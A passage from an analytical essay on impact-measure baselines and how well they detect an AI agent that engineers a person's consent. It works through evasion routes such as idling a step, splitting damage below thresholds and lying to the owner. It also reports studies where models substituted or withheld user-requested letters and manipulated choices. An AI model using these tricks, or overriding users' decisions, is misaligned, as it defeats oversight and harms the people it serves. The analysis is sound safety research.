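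Carroll and colleagues assume that the person's possible reward functions, and the way these change, are known. In practice someone would have to learn them from the person's feedback, which mixes preferences with beliefs, moods and biases. Carroll and colleagues think that a change of belief should generally not count as a change of reward function, but in their framework this depends on what the best available learning method can separate. Detecting distortion doesn't require separating beliefs from preferences, since the answer changes either way. Choosing a remedy does require it, because correcting a false belief is much less contentious than deciding which of someone's desires are really theirs.

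### A random recommender as the reference

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) used as their reference the preferences a user would develop if a recommender picked items at random. They called the resulting changes natural preference shifts. A recommender has no obvious way to do nothing, because a user who opens the app has to see something. Ideally, they argued, one would compare a user's preferences with those of someone who had access to all the content and could process it unhindered, but no such user exists, so they used random selection as an approximation. They also tried the user's initial preferences as a reference, which they described as very crude because people change their minds without any interference.

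Their measure resembles distortion. It scores the items that the user chose under the real recommender twice, first with the preferences that the user actually developed and then with the reference preferences, and subtracts the second score from the first. The items stay fixed while the preferences vary, much as the request stays fixed while the situation varies in distortion. The simulated users also decide by the same kind of rule as the owner of the records. They choose an item with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta v}$, where $v$ is its value to them, adjusted for how common the item is among those on offer. For two equally common options worth 7 and $f$, with $\beta = 1$, this gives the formula for P(yes) above. The parameter $\beta$ sets how reliably a person takes the better option, and the amount of distortion depends heavily on it. Lowering the fallback from 10 to 9 raises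 the probability of a yes by 0.07 with $\beta = 1$ and by 0.0003 with $\beta = 4$.

Carroll and colleagues trained recommenders on simulated users whose preferences all began in roughly the same place. One kind of recommender maximised immediate engagement, and another used reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over a longer period. They trained each kind with and without a penalty for departing from the two references. The table gives the average cumulative engagement over 1,000 runs, scored with three sets of preferences.

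| Preferences used for scoring | Immediate, no penalty | Long-term, no penalty | Long-term, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those the user actually developed | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| The user's initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those under a random recommender | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-term recommender scored best when judged by the preferences it had helped to create and worst when judged by the other two sets. The penalty reversed this. The paper calls the loss of engagement slight, but it was about 30%, which put the penalised system below even the one that looked only at immediate engagement. The environment was also built so that changing people's preferences would increase engagement, and the penalty rewarded the same scores that were then used to judge it. The experiment therefore shows that such a penalty can work when the incentive to change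 preferences exists, but it gives little evidence of how strong that incentive is on a real platform.

To estimate a baseline from data, a designer would in practice have to predict users' preferences with a learned model. When Carroll and colleagues trained and scored the recommenders with such a model, it ranked them correctly but gave the unpenalised long-term system, which changed its users most, a total of 7.17, more than double the true figure of 3.36. The estimate for the penalised system was nearly right, at 15.15 against a true figure of 15.52.

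A random reference also differs from inaction in what counts as normal. Picking films at random is fairly harmless, but an agent acting at random on a firm's computers could do damage. Suppose the reference for the records example is an agent that degrades the stable system A half the time and otherwise leaves it alone. The baseline probability of a yes is then 0.50, and the distortion from deliberately degrading A falls from 0.91 to 0.45, although the owner has lost just as much. Using inaction as the reference, as the 2024 paper does, still requires a choice. In the paper's recommender example, the authors had to decide which content would count as doing nothing. They settled on what a site that ranks posts by upvotes would probably show by default, and called the decision somewhat arbitrary.

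## How the stepwise baseline passes consent won by preparation

When the agent cuts the value of system A from 10 to 4, waits a step and then asks, the stepwise baseline gives a distortion of 0. A driving example shows why. Krakovna, who posts on the Alignment Forum as Vika, used it in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020) to explain why she had turned against this baseline.

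An agent earns a reward for driving to the end of a straight road. It has to accelerate to start, but the car then holds a constant speed even if the agent does nothing (a noop). Further along, a pedestrian is crossing at a red light. If the agent does nothing, the car runs the light and hits the pedestrian. To avoid this, the agent has to stop and then accelerate again.

Suppose the deviation measure gives the collision a size of $c$. When the agent accelerates, the inaction rollout from the moving car contains the collision and the rollout from the parked car does not, so the agent receives a penalty of $\beta c$ whether or not it later runs the light. At the next step, the baseline starts from a car already heading for the pedestrian. The collision now happens in both rollouts, so running the light adds no further penalty.

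The penalty for stopping depends on the deviation measure. If the measure counts only losses, saving the pedestrian adds no penalty, but it doesn't cancel the penalty already charged for the collision, and it delays the agent's reward. If the measure takes the absolute difference, the unhurt pedestrian also counts as a deviation, and the agent incurs a second penalty of about $\beta c$. Under either measure, the agent does better by driving on. The initial inaction baseline compares the outcome with one in which the car never left, so an agent that hits the pedestrian keeps incurring a penalty for it.

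The records example follows the same course. The penalties in the table assume a measure that counts only losses.

| Stage | Car | Records | New penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent sets up the harm | It accelerates towards the crossing | It cuts A from 10 to 4 | Full price, once |
| The agent does nothing | The car rolls on | A stays at 4 | None |
| The agent collects its reward | It reaches the end of the road | It asks, and the owner says yes with probability 0.95 | None |
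| The agent could have undone the harm | It could have stopped at the light | It could have restored A before asking | None, but no refund |

In the comments under the post, Stuart Armstrong took the example as a sign that impact measures need to take meaning into account, since a dead pedestrian is bad and a pigeon that flies off the road is not. Krakovna disagreed. She wanted the agent to have a reason to undo any delayed effect it had set up, with the deviation measure giving the pedestrian more weight than the pigeon. In the consent case, a designer who gives more weight to the owner's losses increases the penalty for cutting A, but once the agent has taken that penalty, the request still adds no penalty.

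Another commenter asked why the agent could not compare both driving on and braking with the present state, which would make the collision the bigger change. Turner replied that this baseline gives an agent a strong reason to avoid being shut down, because going from on to off is a large change from the present. The baseline also wouldn't help the owner of the records, because A is already damaged when the agent asks for consent, whereas the pedestrian is still unhurt when the agent has to choose.

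A designer could use the stepwise baseline either to compute the distortion of the owner's answer when the agent makes a request, or to penalise the agent at every step for worsening the owner's fallback position. For the second use, let $v(s)$ be the value of A in state $s$ and the penalty be $\beta \cdot \max(0,\, v(s'_t) - v(s_t))$. An agent can get past these checks in several ways, and each needs a separate fix.

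### Waiting one step before asking

If the agent asks immediately after cutting A, the check detects the distortion. The cut was the agent's last action, so the baseline is the world without the cut. A is worth 10 in that world and 4 in the actual one, and the distortion is 0.91.

A single idle step after the preparation removes the whole penalty. The agent's last action is then a noop, and the stepwise baseline is the state that would have followed if that last action had been a noop. As *stepwise inaction and non indexical impact measures* points out, the actual and baseline states then coincide, so the penalty is zero for any measure of the distance between them. (If the world involves chance, the two states can still differ.) Any other action that leaves A and the owner alone, such as reading a log file, would also work.

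A designer could look further back and compare the present with a world in which the agent had done nothing for its last ten steps. The agent would then have to wait ten steps between preparing and asking. The delay it will accept depends on how heavily it discounts the future. Cutting A makes a yes about 20 times as likely, so with a discount factor of 0.99 and no other penalty, a prepared request delayed by $n$ steps beats an immediate honest one as long as $0.99^n \times 20 > 1$, which holds for delays of up to almost 300 steps.

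### Paying for the damage once

The penalty on damage doesn't depend on when the agent asks. At step 1 the rollouts compare an A worth 4 with an A worth 10 at every later step, so the penalty is $6\beta$. This is the right amount for the damage, but the agent can decide that getting a yes is worth the penalty.

Let $G$ be the agent's reward for moving the records. Cutting A raises the probability of a yes by 0.905, so, ignoring discounting, the agent benefits from cutting A whenever $0.905\,G > 6\beta$. With $\beta = 1$ and $G = 10$, cutting A adds 9.05 to its expected reward and incurs a penalty of 6. The agent has already incurred that penalty when it asks at step 3, and a check of the request itself finds a distortion of 0.

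If the agent can choose how far to lower A, the penalty limits the damage but doesn't prevent it. The agent's net reward is $G \cdot P(\text{yes}) - \beta(10 - f)$, where $f$ is how much of A remains. This is highest where $P(\text{yes})\,(1 - P(\text{yes})) = \beta/G$. With the same numbers, the agent lowers A to about 4.9 instead of 4.

Lindner and colleagues describe the same one-time penalty for an agent that opens the front door on its way to the shop. If the door stays open, wind will blow in and knock over a vase. The agent receives the penalty for the vase when it opens the door, even if it then closes it. Since the agent can't undo the penalty, the penalty gives it no reason to close the door. Likewise, it gives an AI no reason to repair A before asking.

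A $\beta$ above about $0.17\,G$ would stop the agent from cutting A at all, which counts in favour of the penalty. At about $0.15\,G$ the full cut to 4 stops being worthwhile, but a cut to about 5.7 is still worthwhile until $\beta$ reaches the higher value. The designer has to find a large enough $\beta$, though, and a common method for finding it fails here. In their 2020 paper on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues choose the highest $\beta$ that still lets the agent complete its task. They were not thinking of tasks that somebody has to approve. An honest agent in the records example gets permission only 5% of the time, so a designer who counts a completed move as success will keep lowering $\beta$ until the agent succeeds, which it will do by preparing. Raising $\beta$ can also stop the agent from acting altogether. Lindner and colleagues warn that anything but a small penalty does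 this where ordinary actions have large and unpredictable consequences.

Delaying the damage doesn't much change the trade-off between reward and penalty. If the cut takes effect only after 100 steps, the penalty from the summed rollouts is about 2.2 instead of 6, because they discount later losses. The reward that depends on the damage also comes 100 steps later, and it shrinks by the same factor if the designer discounts rewards and penalties alike. Turner and colleagues' single-step rollouts are easier to evade, since the agent only has to delay the damage past the step they cover.

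### Rollouts that never contain the request

According to one of the comments on *stepwise inaction and non indexical impact measures*, an inaction rollout compares the agent's action followed by $k$ noops with $k+1$ noops. The rollouts can show A falling from 10 to 4, but they can't show the owner's probability of saying yes rising from 0.05 to 0.95, because the agent makes no request of the owner in either sequence.

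The penalty therefore depends on how much the agent damages the fallback, not on how much it distorts the owner's consent. Lowering the fallback from 7.5 to 6.5 incurs a penalty of $\beta$, while lowering it from 20 to 11 incurs $9\beta$ and changes the owner's answer far less. The penalty for influence is smallest when the owner is almost undecided, which is also when influence is most likely to determine the answer.

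The agent can influence the owner without incurring a penalty. If it falsely tells the owner that A is failing, A stays at 10 in both rollouts and the penalty is zero, although the owner now says yes with probability 0.95. A designer could extend the measure to cover the owner's beliefs. It would then detect the changed belief, but the rollout would still need to include a question to the owner to show how that belief affects the answer.

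Krakovna suggested a different kind of rollout in a reply under Vika's post. The designer picks a random number $N$, simulates the agent's policy and the inaction policy for $N$ steps from the start, and compares the resulting states. She proposed this to get a penalty that doesn't depend on how many steps have passed, but the simulation would also cover the request. In the records example, it does so whenever $N$ is 3 or more.

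Simulating the agent's policy requires a complete model of the environment, not just of what noops lead to. To judge consent, that model has to include how the owner decides, and the designer has to insert the same request into the inaction rollout so that there are two answers to compare. Lindner and colleagues also call for new rollout policies, because they think the existing ones handle delayed effects badly. But a comparison that runs from the start is the initial inaction baseline worked out in advance, rather than a stepwise baseline.

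### Six small cuts

A designer who doesn't want an alarm for every trivial change will allow some deviation at each step. Suppose the allowance is a loss of 1. If the agent then lowers A six times, by 1 each time, every cut passes.

| Cut | Value of A afterwards | P(yes) | Distortion against stepwise inaction | Distortion against initial inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
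| 2 | 8 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.88 | 0.15 | 0.83 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.91 |

Each distortion is the one the designer would find if the agent asked immediately after that cut. None of the stepwise values exceeds 0.23, so an allowance of 0.25 would also let all of them through. Even without the idle step, an agent that asks straight after the sixth cut produces a stepwise distortion of 0.07, which most monitors would probably ignore.

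Splitting the damage helps only against a threshold. In a static world, where nothing changes unless the agent acts, a noop leaves everything as it was. The stepwise baseline state is then the previous state, $v(s'_t) = v(s_{t-1})$, and the losses over $n$ steps satisfy

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} \max\big(0,\, v(s_{t-1}) - v(s_t)\big) \;\ge\; \sum_{t=1}^{n} \big(v(s_{t-1}) - v(s_t)\big) = v(s_0) - v(s_n)$$

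The inequality holds because replacing negative terms with zero never lowers the sum. On the right, each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last values remain. For system A, the right-hand side is $10 - 4 = 6$, so the agent's stepwise losses add up to at least 6 however it divides the damage. They add up to more than 6 if it repairs A between damaging steps.

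An agent penalized in proportion to each loss therefore gains almost nothing by splitting. If it discounts later penalties by a factor of 0.99 per step, the penalties for six cuts total $5.85\beta$ instead of $6\beta$. But splitting also delays the request by five steps, which reduces the expected reward by about 5%. With $\beta = 1$ and $G = 10$, the agent avoids 0.15 in penalties but loses 0.47 in expected reward. A threshold discards the small losses before they can be added up, whereas a check that keeps a running total would catch them.

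The inequality can fail when the world changes by itself. Suppose a first cut of 1 destabilises A, and A then loses another 5 without further action by the agent. Without rollouts, the stepwise losses add up to 1, because the later decline is part of the baseline at every step. If rollouts are used and the model predicts the decline, the agent is penalised for nearly all of it when it makes the cut.

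### A request that looks like a favour

Once A is down to 4, a check that compares moving to B with doing nothing at that moment will correctly show a gain for the owner, from 4 to 7. The same move would have been a loss of 3 if the agent had asked while A was still worth 10.

Suppose the penalty covers the value of whichever system holds the records. If the measure counts only losses, an honest agent that gets permission is penalized $3\beta$ for the move, while an agent that has already degraded A is not penalized for it. If the measure is the absolute difference, both are penalized $3\beta$. The absolute difference does better here, but Krakovna and colleagues noted in their 2018 paper that it can also hinder the agent from making desirable changes. A designer who wants an assistant that improves things therefore has a good reason to count only losses, and the agent's preparation then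 makes the request look harmless.

The total penalty over the whole sequence still differs between the two agents. Counting only losses, it is $6\beta$ for the agent that prepared and at most $3\beta$ for the honest one. The problem comes from judging the request by itself. That is the natural way to build an approval screen, since the person decides on one action at a time, and most people would accept "better than what you have now" as a reason to agree.

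### When forgetting is right

The stepwise baseline does catch some preparation, such as when an agent damages the person's fallback position and immediately asks for consent. With accurate rollouts and a measure that covers what the person stands to lose, it penalizes the agent when the agent causes the damage, even if the damage appears much later. A high enough $\beta$ makes this penalty outweigh what the agent gains. The baseline also doesn't penalize an honest agent for a decline that would have happened anyway.

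The stepwise baseline leaves out the effects of earlier steps by design. Krakovna and colleagues explained in 2018 that it prevents offsetting by penalising each transition only once, at the same moment as the reward for it. That works when the same action has the effect and earns the reward, as taking the vase off the conveyor belt does. But an agent that prepares a request is penalised at step 1 and earns its reward at step 3, when the baseline already includes the damage.

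In her AXRP interview, Krakovna and the host, Daniel Filan, discussed an AI system that develops a cure for cancer. People then live longer and do things they would not have done otherwise. No designer could list all those consequences in the reward function, and a fixed baseline would count every one of them as a deviation, so in this case it is right to update the baseline and stop counting them. Krakovna contrasted these effects with those of opening a door on the way to the shop, which nobody wanted from the errand and the agent should undo.

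The stepwise baseline treats the two alike because it includes every action's effects one step later, whatever the action's purpose. The damage to A is like the open door in that the owner never asked for it and the agent needed it only to get consent. A person's approval would be a better reason to stop counting an action's effects than the passing of one step, and a reset baseline works roughly that way.

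### Changing what doing nothing would lead to

Besides working around the comparison, the agent can change what it is compared with. Armstrong commented under Krakovna's post that the red-light example shows that the stepwise penalty is time-inconsistent, meaning that an agent's current preferences can conflict with its later ones. He had already argued that a time-inconsistent agent may restrict its own future options to lower its penalty.

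His example is a robot in a gridworld. It gets a reward for reaching a blue button and a penalty for each move that changes its ability to reach a red button, which would be worth $p$. From $n$ squares away, the robot could get a discounted reward of $p\gamma^n$ for reaching the red button, so moving from $n$ to $m$ squares away incurs a penalty of $p\,|\gamma^n - \gamma^m|$. The robot starts 7 squares from the red button. The direct route to the blue button takes 8 steps and passes within 3 squares of the red one, so the robot's ability to reach the red button rises and then falls, and the penalties add up to $2p(\gamma^3 - \gamma^7)$. A detour that stays away from the red button takes 46 steps.

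If the robot first blocks itself from moving south for $n > 30$ turns, it can't reach the red button during that time, and it receives a single penalty of $p(\gamma^7 - \gamma^{n+3})$ for the lost access. It can then take the direct route without further penalty, because no step on that route lets it reach the red button any sooner. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the total penalty for the direct route is $0.50p$ without the block and between $0.45p$ and $0.48p$ with it. The robot never wanted to press the red button, and it gives up the option only because its ordinary movements are penalized while it has that option.

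The size of the incentive depends on the numbers. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the robot loses at least $0.22p$ from a block of that length and saves only $0.08p$, so it would need a shorter one to benefit. Armstrong found that the robot can also have the same reason to restrict itself under the starting-state and initial inaction baselines.

Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, replied that penalties of this kind normally give the agent a reward that depends only on its current situation, and that agents with such rewards are usually time-consistent. He thought the example was an exception because the restriction is outside the modelled environment but still changes the penalty. The designer can bring it inside by adding a state variable that records whether the robot has restricted itself. This removes the formal inconsistency, but the fault that Shah clarified remains, because the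 reward then depends on that variable, and nobody wanted it to.

Armstrong later attributed the problem to measures of what the agent could achieve if it tried, such as attainable utility, rather than to the baseline's moving forward at every step. A measure of distortion should then be fairly safe from it, since distortion depends on what the owner would answer, but the owner's options sometimes depend on what the agent can do. For example, refusing and demanding A's memory back helps the owner only if someone can restore it. If the agent has meanwhile given up the access rights it would need to restore the memory, and nobody else can restore it, refusal is worth 4 again. Inaction rollouts that track only the value of A don't register this loss, because an agent that does nothing never restores anything.

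An agent can do more damage by making its own inaction harmful. Suppose an automatic process keeps A at 10, and the agent replaces it with maintenance it must do itself at every step. If the agent stops, A drops to 4, so the stepwise baseline now has A at 4. The agent then stops the maintenance, which counts as a noop and incurs no penalty, and asks whether it may move the records. The distortion measured against stepwise inaction is 0. With the absolute difference, the agent would even have been penalized for each step of maintenance, because a working A differs from one that has dropped to 4.

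With good rollouts, the agent would receive a penalty of about $6\beta$ when it took over the maintenance, just as the car receives one for accelerating. It would receive none if the owner had handed over that job before anyone switched on the penalty. Lindner and colleagues think unsafe inaction is a particular problem for the stepwise baseline, but they add that starting from the beginning doesn't always help. For example, if an agent takes over a moving car from a human driver, doing nothing from the start leads to a crash.

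In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues recognised a problem with their baseline when the agent drives a car. On a winding road, a noop at any moment leads to a crash, so the agent isn't penalised for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilt it anyway. The agent can also be wrongly penalised each time it turns the wheel to stay on the road. They suggested following the road as a better default than a noop, but found it hard to define such a default for tasks in general. In the comments on Krakovna's 2020 post, Turner proposed training a simpler policy to supply the normal behaviour in each state.

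For system A, the default could be the maintenance the owner has come to rely on. Neglect would then count as a deviation, and an agent that let A drop and immediately asked would get a distortion of 0.91. But the agent could instead let A drop, return to normal maintenance for one step with A at 4, and then ask.

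## Where measuring from the start goes wrong

An agent can evade the stepwise baseline by degrading system A and then waiting a step. But if A was stable, the starting-state and initial inaction baselines, which measure from the beginning, both give a distortion of 0.91 however long the agent waits. They go wrong when something other than the agent changes A or the owner, or when the owner has come to depend on the agent.

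### Holding the owner to the starting state

When A declines from 10 to 5 by itself, the person agrees to an honest request with probability 0.88, and measuring from the starting state gives a distortion of 0.83. People often agree to replace a thing because the old one has worn out, so a monitor that used this baseline would reject many honest requests.

Penalising the agent for distortion makes matters worse. Let $G$ be its reward for moving the records and $\lambda$ the penalty for a distortion of 1. If the agent lets A decline and then asks, it gets $0.88G - 0.83\lambda$ on average. If it keeps A's value at 10 before asking, it gets $0.05G$ and no penalty, which is better whenever $\lambda > G$. The owner gains from this, because the records stay on a system worth 10. But the agent has the same incentive when the firm's engineers are deliberately moving memory from A to a database that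 needs it more. Keeping A at 10 would then override their decision, much as the agents in the Sushi experiment took the dish off the belt before anyone could eat it.

The agent can interfere with opinions in the same way. Suppose an article reporting that the supplier will soon stop supporting A would lead the owner to value A at 5. The agent can keep the distortion at 0 by hiding the article, or bring it back to 0 by talking the owner out of their worry after they read it. Carroll and colleagues found this kind of lock-in when they scored an agent by a person's initial preferences. Here it also affects the person's answers, and hiding an article is probably less work than maintaining a server.

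Language models can hold users to an earlier view without any such penalty. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, had six models talk for ten rounds with a simulated executive about Alex, a senior employee whom the executive had removed. The executive then asked for a letter that went against the conversation. After rounds spent mostly defending the removal, this was an offer to take Alex back, and after rounds spent regretting it, an announcement that ruled out Alex's return. Without the earlier conversation, five of the models wrote all 130 letters requested. After the conversation, the same five wrote 153 of 225. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote only 4 of 45, and usually asked the executive to explain or reconsider.

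In another scenario, a founder decided during the conversation to keep the company private and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 responses carried out that decision. In another 36, the email announced a pause or a delay instead, and the remaining 45 withheld the email.

These models weren't minimising a distance from the user's earlier view, so the experiment doesn't test the penalty. The executive also gave no reason for the reversal, and many human assistants would have asked for one. Two of the five models resisted mainly when the executive wanted Alex back. But Claude resisted in both directions, so a fixed opinion about Alex doesn't explain its behaviour. Claude treated the user's earlier statements as a reason to hold back the current request, and a designer who penalises departures from the starting state would be training an agent to do the same.

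### Damage that would have happened anyway

Under the initial inaction baseline, the honest agent's distortion is 0 because A declines in the hypothetical world too, so the agent gains nothing by hiding articles. But if the agent deliberately cuts A to 4, the distortion is only 0.07 if A would have fallen to 5 anyway, and 0 if A would have fallen to 4 anyway.

The reason is visible in the filter that Krakovna and colleagues built to prevent interference. They imagine two agents that both set out to complete some future task. One starts from the present state and needs $n$ steps, and the other starts from the baseline state and needs $n'$. In a deterministic environment the agent's auxiliary reward for that task is proportional to

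$$\gamma^{\max(n,\,n')} = \min\big(\gamma^{n},\, \gamma^{n'}\big)$$

so it can never exceed what the baseline would allow. If the task is impossible in the baseline, $n'$ is infinite and the reward is 0 whatever the agent does. The agent then has no reason to rescue the option, which is what the filter is for, but it has no reason to leave the option alone either.

Krakovna and colleagues justify the filter by saying that an agent does not cause the bad outcomes of a default course of action. This is true of an agent that stands by while A declines, but an agent that cuts A's memory has caused the damage. The filter exempts both agents because it compares only states, not their causes.

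The low figure has some justification. Without the agent, the owner's fallback would have been 5 at the time of the request, and the agent took away only 1. The distortion also equals the agent's gain in the probability of a yes, which would have been 0.88 if it had waited honestly for the decline and was 0.95 after it cut A. So the baseline overlooks the most damage when the agent has the least to gain from causing it.

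The owner can still lose a good deal before the request. Suppose A would have been worth 10 at the time of the cut, 7.5 one step later and 5 one step after that. Because of the cut, the owner loses 6, then 3.5, then 1, for a total of 10.5. The distortion is 0.91 if the agent asks at once, 0.58 after one step and 0.07 after two. An agent that can predict which systems are about to fail could damage them early and delay the request until they would have declined about that far anyway. Measuring distortion only at the request misses the loss before it, though a penalty on the fallback position at every step would include that loss.

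Several agents can produce the same result even without natural decline. Suppose a firm runs two agents that each earn a reward when the records move to B, and either would cut A to 4 if it found A still in good order. One agent makes the cut. If it had done nothing, the other would have made the same cut, so its distortion measured against its own inaction is 0. The second agent did nothing, so its distortion is also 0. The owner has lost 6, but neither agent has a positive score. The designer can fix this by using a baseline in which every agent under the firm's control does nothing, but this only works for agents the designer knows about.

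### When the owner depends on the agent

Suppose the agent has looked after A for two years, and the firm has let its administrators go. If the agent had done nothing, A would now be worth perhaps 1. With that fallback, the owner would agree to move to B with probability 0.998. The agent now cuts A's value from 10 to 4 and asks the owner to move. The owner agrees with probability 0.95, so the distortion is −0.04, and by this measure the agent has made agreement slightly less likely. The distortion can't exceed 0.003 whatever the agent does, because the owner would almost certainly agree at the baseline.

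The result depends on what "nothing" means. A firm that had never bought the agent would have kept its administrators, and A would still be worth 10, which makes the distortion 0.91 against that baseline. Lindner and colleagues noted the slight difference between an absent agent and an idle one, and after two years of dependence that difference changes the result.

The winding road, where a noop means a crash, is a more extreme case. If the agent took over from a human driver while the car was moving, the car in the baseline left the road at the first bend. When the agent asks the passenger half an hour later whether it may take a toll road, the passenger in the baseline is in a wreck and possibly dead. There may be no baseline answer to compare with the real one, and any route looks better than the crash.

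Lindner and colleagues conclude that a baseline should represent a safe policy, one under which the system harms neither its surroundings nor itself. An expert could design such a policy by hand, but they warn that this takes a lot of time and isn't always feasible. For tasks that need continuous control, they think researchers have to work out how to design a safe baseline before they can use impact penalties.

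Krakovna and colleagues had taken the opposite view a few months earlier, that the baseline policy represents what happens by default and needn't be safe or effective. They left the choice of policy to future work. Their view is suited to separating an agent's effects from everything else that happens, but it works less well for consent, because a person who would be ruined without the agent will agree to almost anything in the baseline. If the baseline policy is competent maintenance, the agent that cuts A to 4 gets a distortion of 0.91 even after two years of dependence. But whoever writes that policy also decides how good a fallback the owner was entitled to, which is a question for theories of coercion.

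The self-driving car company Waymo (2026) has a partial answer for driving, a simulated driver called ReD that it uses as a benchmark for how its cars behave. ReD imitates a careful and competent human who updates beliefs as a situation develops, allows for uncertainty about what other road users intend, and brakes, swerves or does both. Such a driver stays on a winding road, so the baseline would contain a passenger who can answer. However, Waymo built ReD to judge evasive manoeuvres. It could do so because people broadly agree on what competent driving looks like, but they agree much less on what a competent assistant would have done with somebody's records, let alone with their opinions.

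### What the person expected

Researchers have also discussed comparing the agent's conduct with what the person expected it to do. This is closer to how people talk about being affected by others. If a driver swerves into your lane, you compare this with the driver staying in the other lane. The initial inaction baseline would compare it with the driver never having left the garage. Applied to every driver, this baseline would compare traffic with permanently empty roads, so everyone else in traffic would count as having an impact on you because they keep you from driving at 120 miles an hour. It is also unclear when a human's inaction should begin. In a simulation, the start of the episode is the obvious choice, but an assistant that has worked for someone for years, much like a human, has no obvious starting point.

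In the records example, an owner who depends on the agent expects it to keep A at 10, so a cut to 4 gives a distortion of 0.91. The expectation baseline therefore accounts for dependence without anyone having to imagine two years of neglect.

The reply is that an expectation is a counterfactual too. To use it, someone has to find out what the person expected, which the person may find hard to state, and then model how the world would have gone if that had happened. The person may also have more than one expectation, since people can be surprised by what somebody did and still feel they should have seen it coming. The idea's defenders accept that nobody knows how to turn it into code. They offer it as an account of what feels like an impact to a person, and for that purpose it can stay vague.

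Using the owner's expectations as the baseline has two further faults when judging consent. An owner who doesn't know that A is declining expects it to be worth 10, so an honest agent that asks when A has reached 5 gets a distortion of 0.83, just as it does with the starting-state baseline. A dishonest agent can also lower the owner's expectations. If it spends a month warning that A is fragile, the owner may come to expect a value of 4, and cutting A to 4 then gives a distortion of 0. The designer could write down the owner's expectations before the agent starts work, but they would go out of date, and the agent would again be judged against expectations the owner no longer holds.

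### Estimating the answer nobody gave

For owner $i$, let $Y_i(1)$ be the answer after the agent's preparation and $Y_i(0)$ the answer to the same request in the baseline, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Nobody ever observes both, but the average distortion over many owners,

$$\bar{D} = \mathbb{E}[Y(1)] - \mathbb{E}[Y(0)]$$

needs only the two averages, and a randomised experiment can supply those. The designer assigns owners to two groups by chance, lets the agent act as usual in one and follow the baseline policy in the other, puts the same request to everyone and subtracts one share of yeses from the other. Chance makes the groups alike on average in everything that happened before.

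A randomised experiment removes the need to forecast whether A would have declined, since systems decline at the same rate in both groups. A forecast can be badly wrong. If a designer thinks that A has a 50% chance of falling to 5 and otherwise stays at 10, the predicted probability of a yes in the baseline is 0.46. The estimated distortion from the cut to 4 is then 0.49, but the true figure is 0.91 if A would have stayed at 10 and 0.07 if it would have fallen to 5. A randomised experiment on an equal mixture of stable and declining systems would also give 0.49, but this would be the correct average for the mixture.

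An average can't show whether a particular owner's yes was genuine, but it limits the possibilities. If 95% agree after preparation and 5% agree in the comparison group, at least 95% of the yeses came from owners who would otherwise have refused. If 88% of the comparison group agree, that share is between 8% and 13%. The smaller effect is also much harder to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a distortion of 0.07 at the usual 5% significance level, the designer needs about 230 owners in each group, while only a handful are needed for a distortion of 0.91.

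The designer still has to choose what happens in the comparison group, which again means choosing a baseline. Three recent experiments on AI influence used different comparison conditions.

Yang compared different responses from an AI assistant after an identical history. The 360 participants managed an imaginary $10,000 investment in a startup and wrote a letter supporting it with the assistant, whose replies the researchers had scripted. When the lead investor withdrew most of its money, all the participants chose to withdraw too and told the assistant to prepare a cancellation letter. The assistant complied in one group, but in another it presented, without comment, a letter that only suspended the investment.

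*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares a manipulative AI with a neutral one. Its 233 participants each considered three imaginary problems, about either purchases or emotional difficulties such as a quarrel with a friend. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones, and participants rated all four before and after at least ten turns of conversation with GPT-4o, now an old model. The neutral version had instructions to help the user. The manipulative version scored 100 points if the user chose a particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful one and none for the good one.

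In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran nine experiments on public policy, investments and health supplements, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants talked with Gemini 3 Pro, which was given the hidden goal of winning them over to one side. One version was told to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt, while another was told not to deceive. A comparison group used no AI and instead turned over cards with arguments on them.

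The table gives results for the substituted letter, the simpler of Sabour and colleagues' two manipulative agents, and the version of Gemini told to manipulate.

| Experiment | Comparison group | Outcome | With manipulation | In the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang | Compliant AI | Sent a cancellation letter, as they had asked | 11.7% | 88.3% |
| Yang | Compliant AI | Finally preferred suspension to cancellation | 70.0% | 43.3% |
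| Sabour and colleagues, purchases | Neutral AI | Moved to a harmful option | 61.4% | 28.3% |
| Sabour and colleagues, emotional problems | Neutral AI | Moved to a harmful option | 42.3% | 12.8% |
| Akbulut and colleagues, investments | Cards, no AI | Changed sides | 65.1% | 35.2% |
| Akbulut and colleagues, health | Cards, no AI | Changed sides | 55.1% | 46.3% |

#### A compliant AI

Yang's design works like the stepwise baseline. Everything up to the assistant's last response is the same in both groups, including the letter of support that participants had just written with it, so the comparison measures only the effect of that response. The effect on participants' final preference is 27 percentage points. Measured from the starting state, when everyone had just chosen to withdraw, the change is 70 points. The two figures differ because 43% of participants went back on their decision even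 when the assistant simply did as they asked. The earlier work with the AI may have influenced them, or they may have had second thoughts of their own. A group that had never worked with the assistant could have helped separate these explanations.

The letter itself clearly had an effect. Of the 60 people who received the substituted letter, 45 sent it, and 11 of those 45 later said they had wanted to cancel. Participants rated the assistant as no more inclined to question their decision than the compliant one. They could only send the letter, hold it or ask for changes, not edit it themselves, and no real money was at stake. The 75% rate may therefore not carry over to people who write and send their own letters. The result is still close to a consent problem, because participants approved an action different from the one they had asked for.

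Yang also tested an assistant that first asked whether the participant wanted to hear its view. Only 61% of that group sent a letter, compared with 88% of the group with the compliant assistant, although every letter sent was a real cancellation. Even a polite request that people are free to refuse can therefore change what they do. This is a reason to include the same request in both situations when measuring distortion, as the definition requires.

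#### A neutral AI

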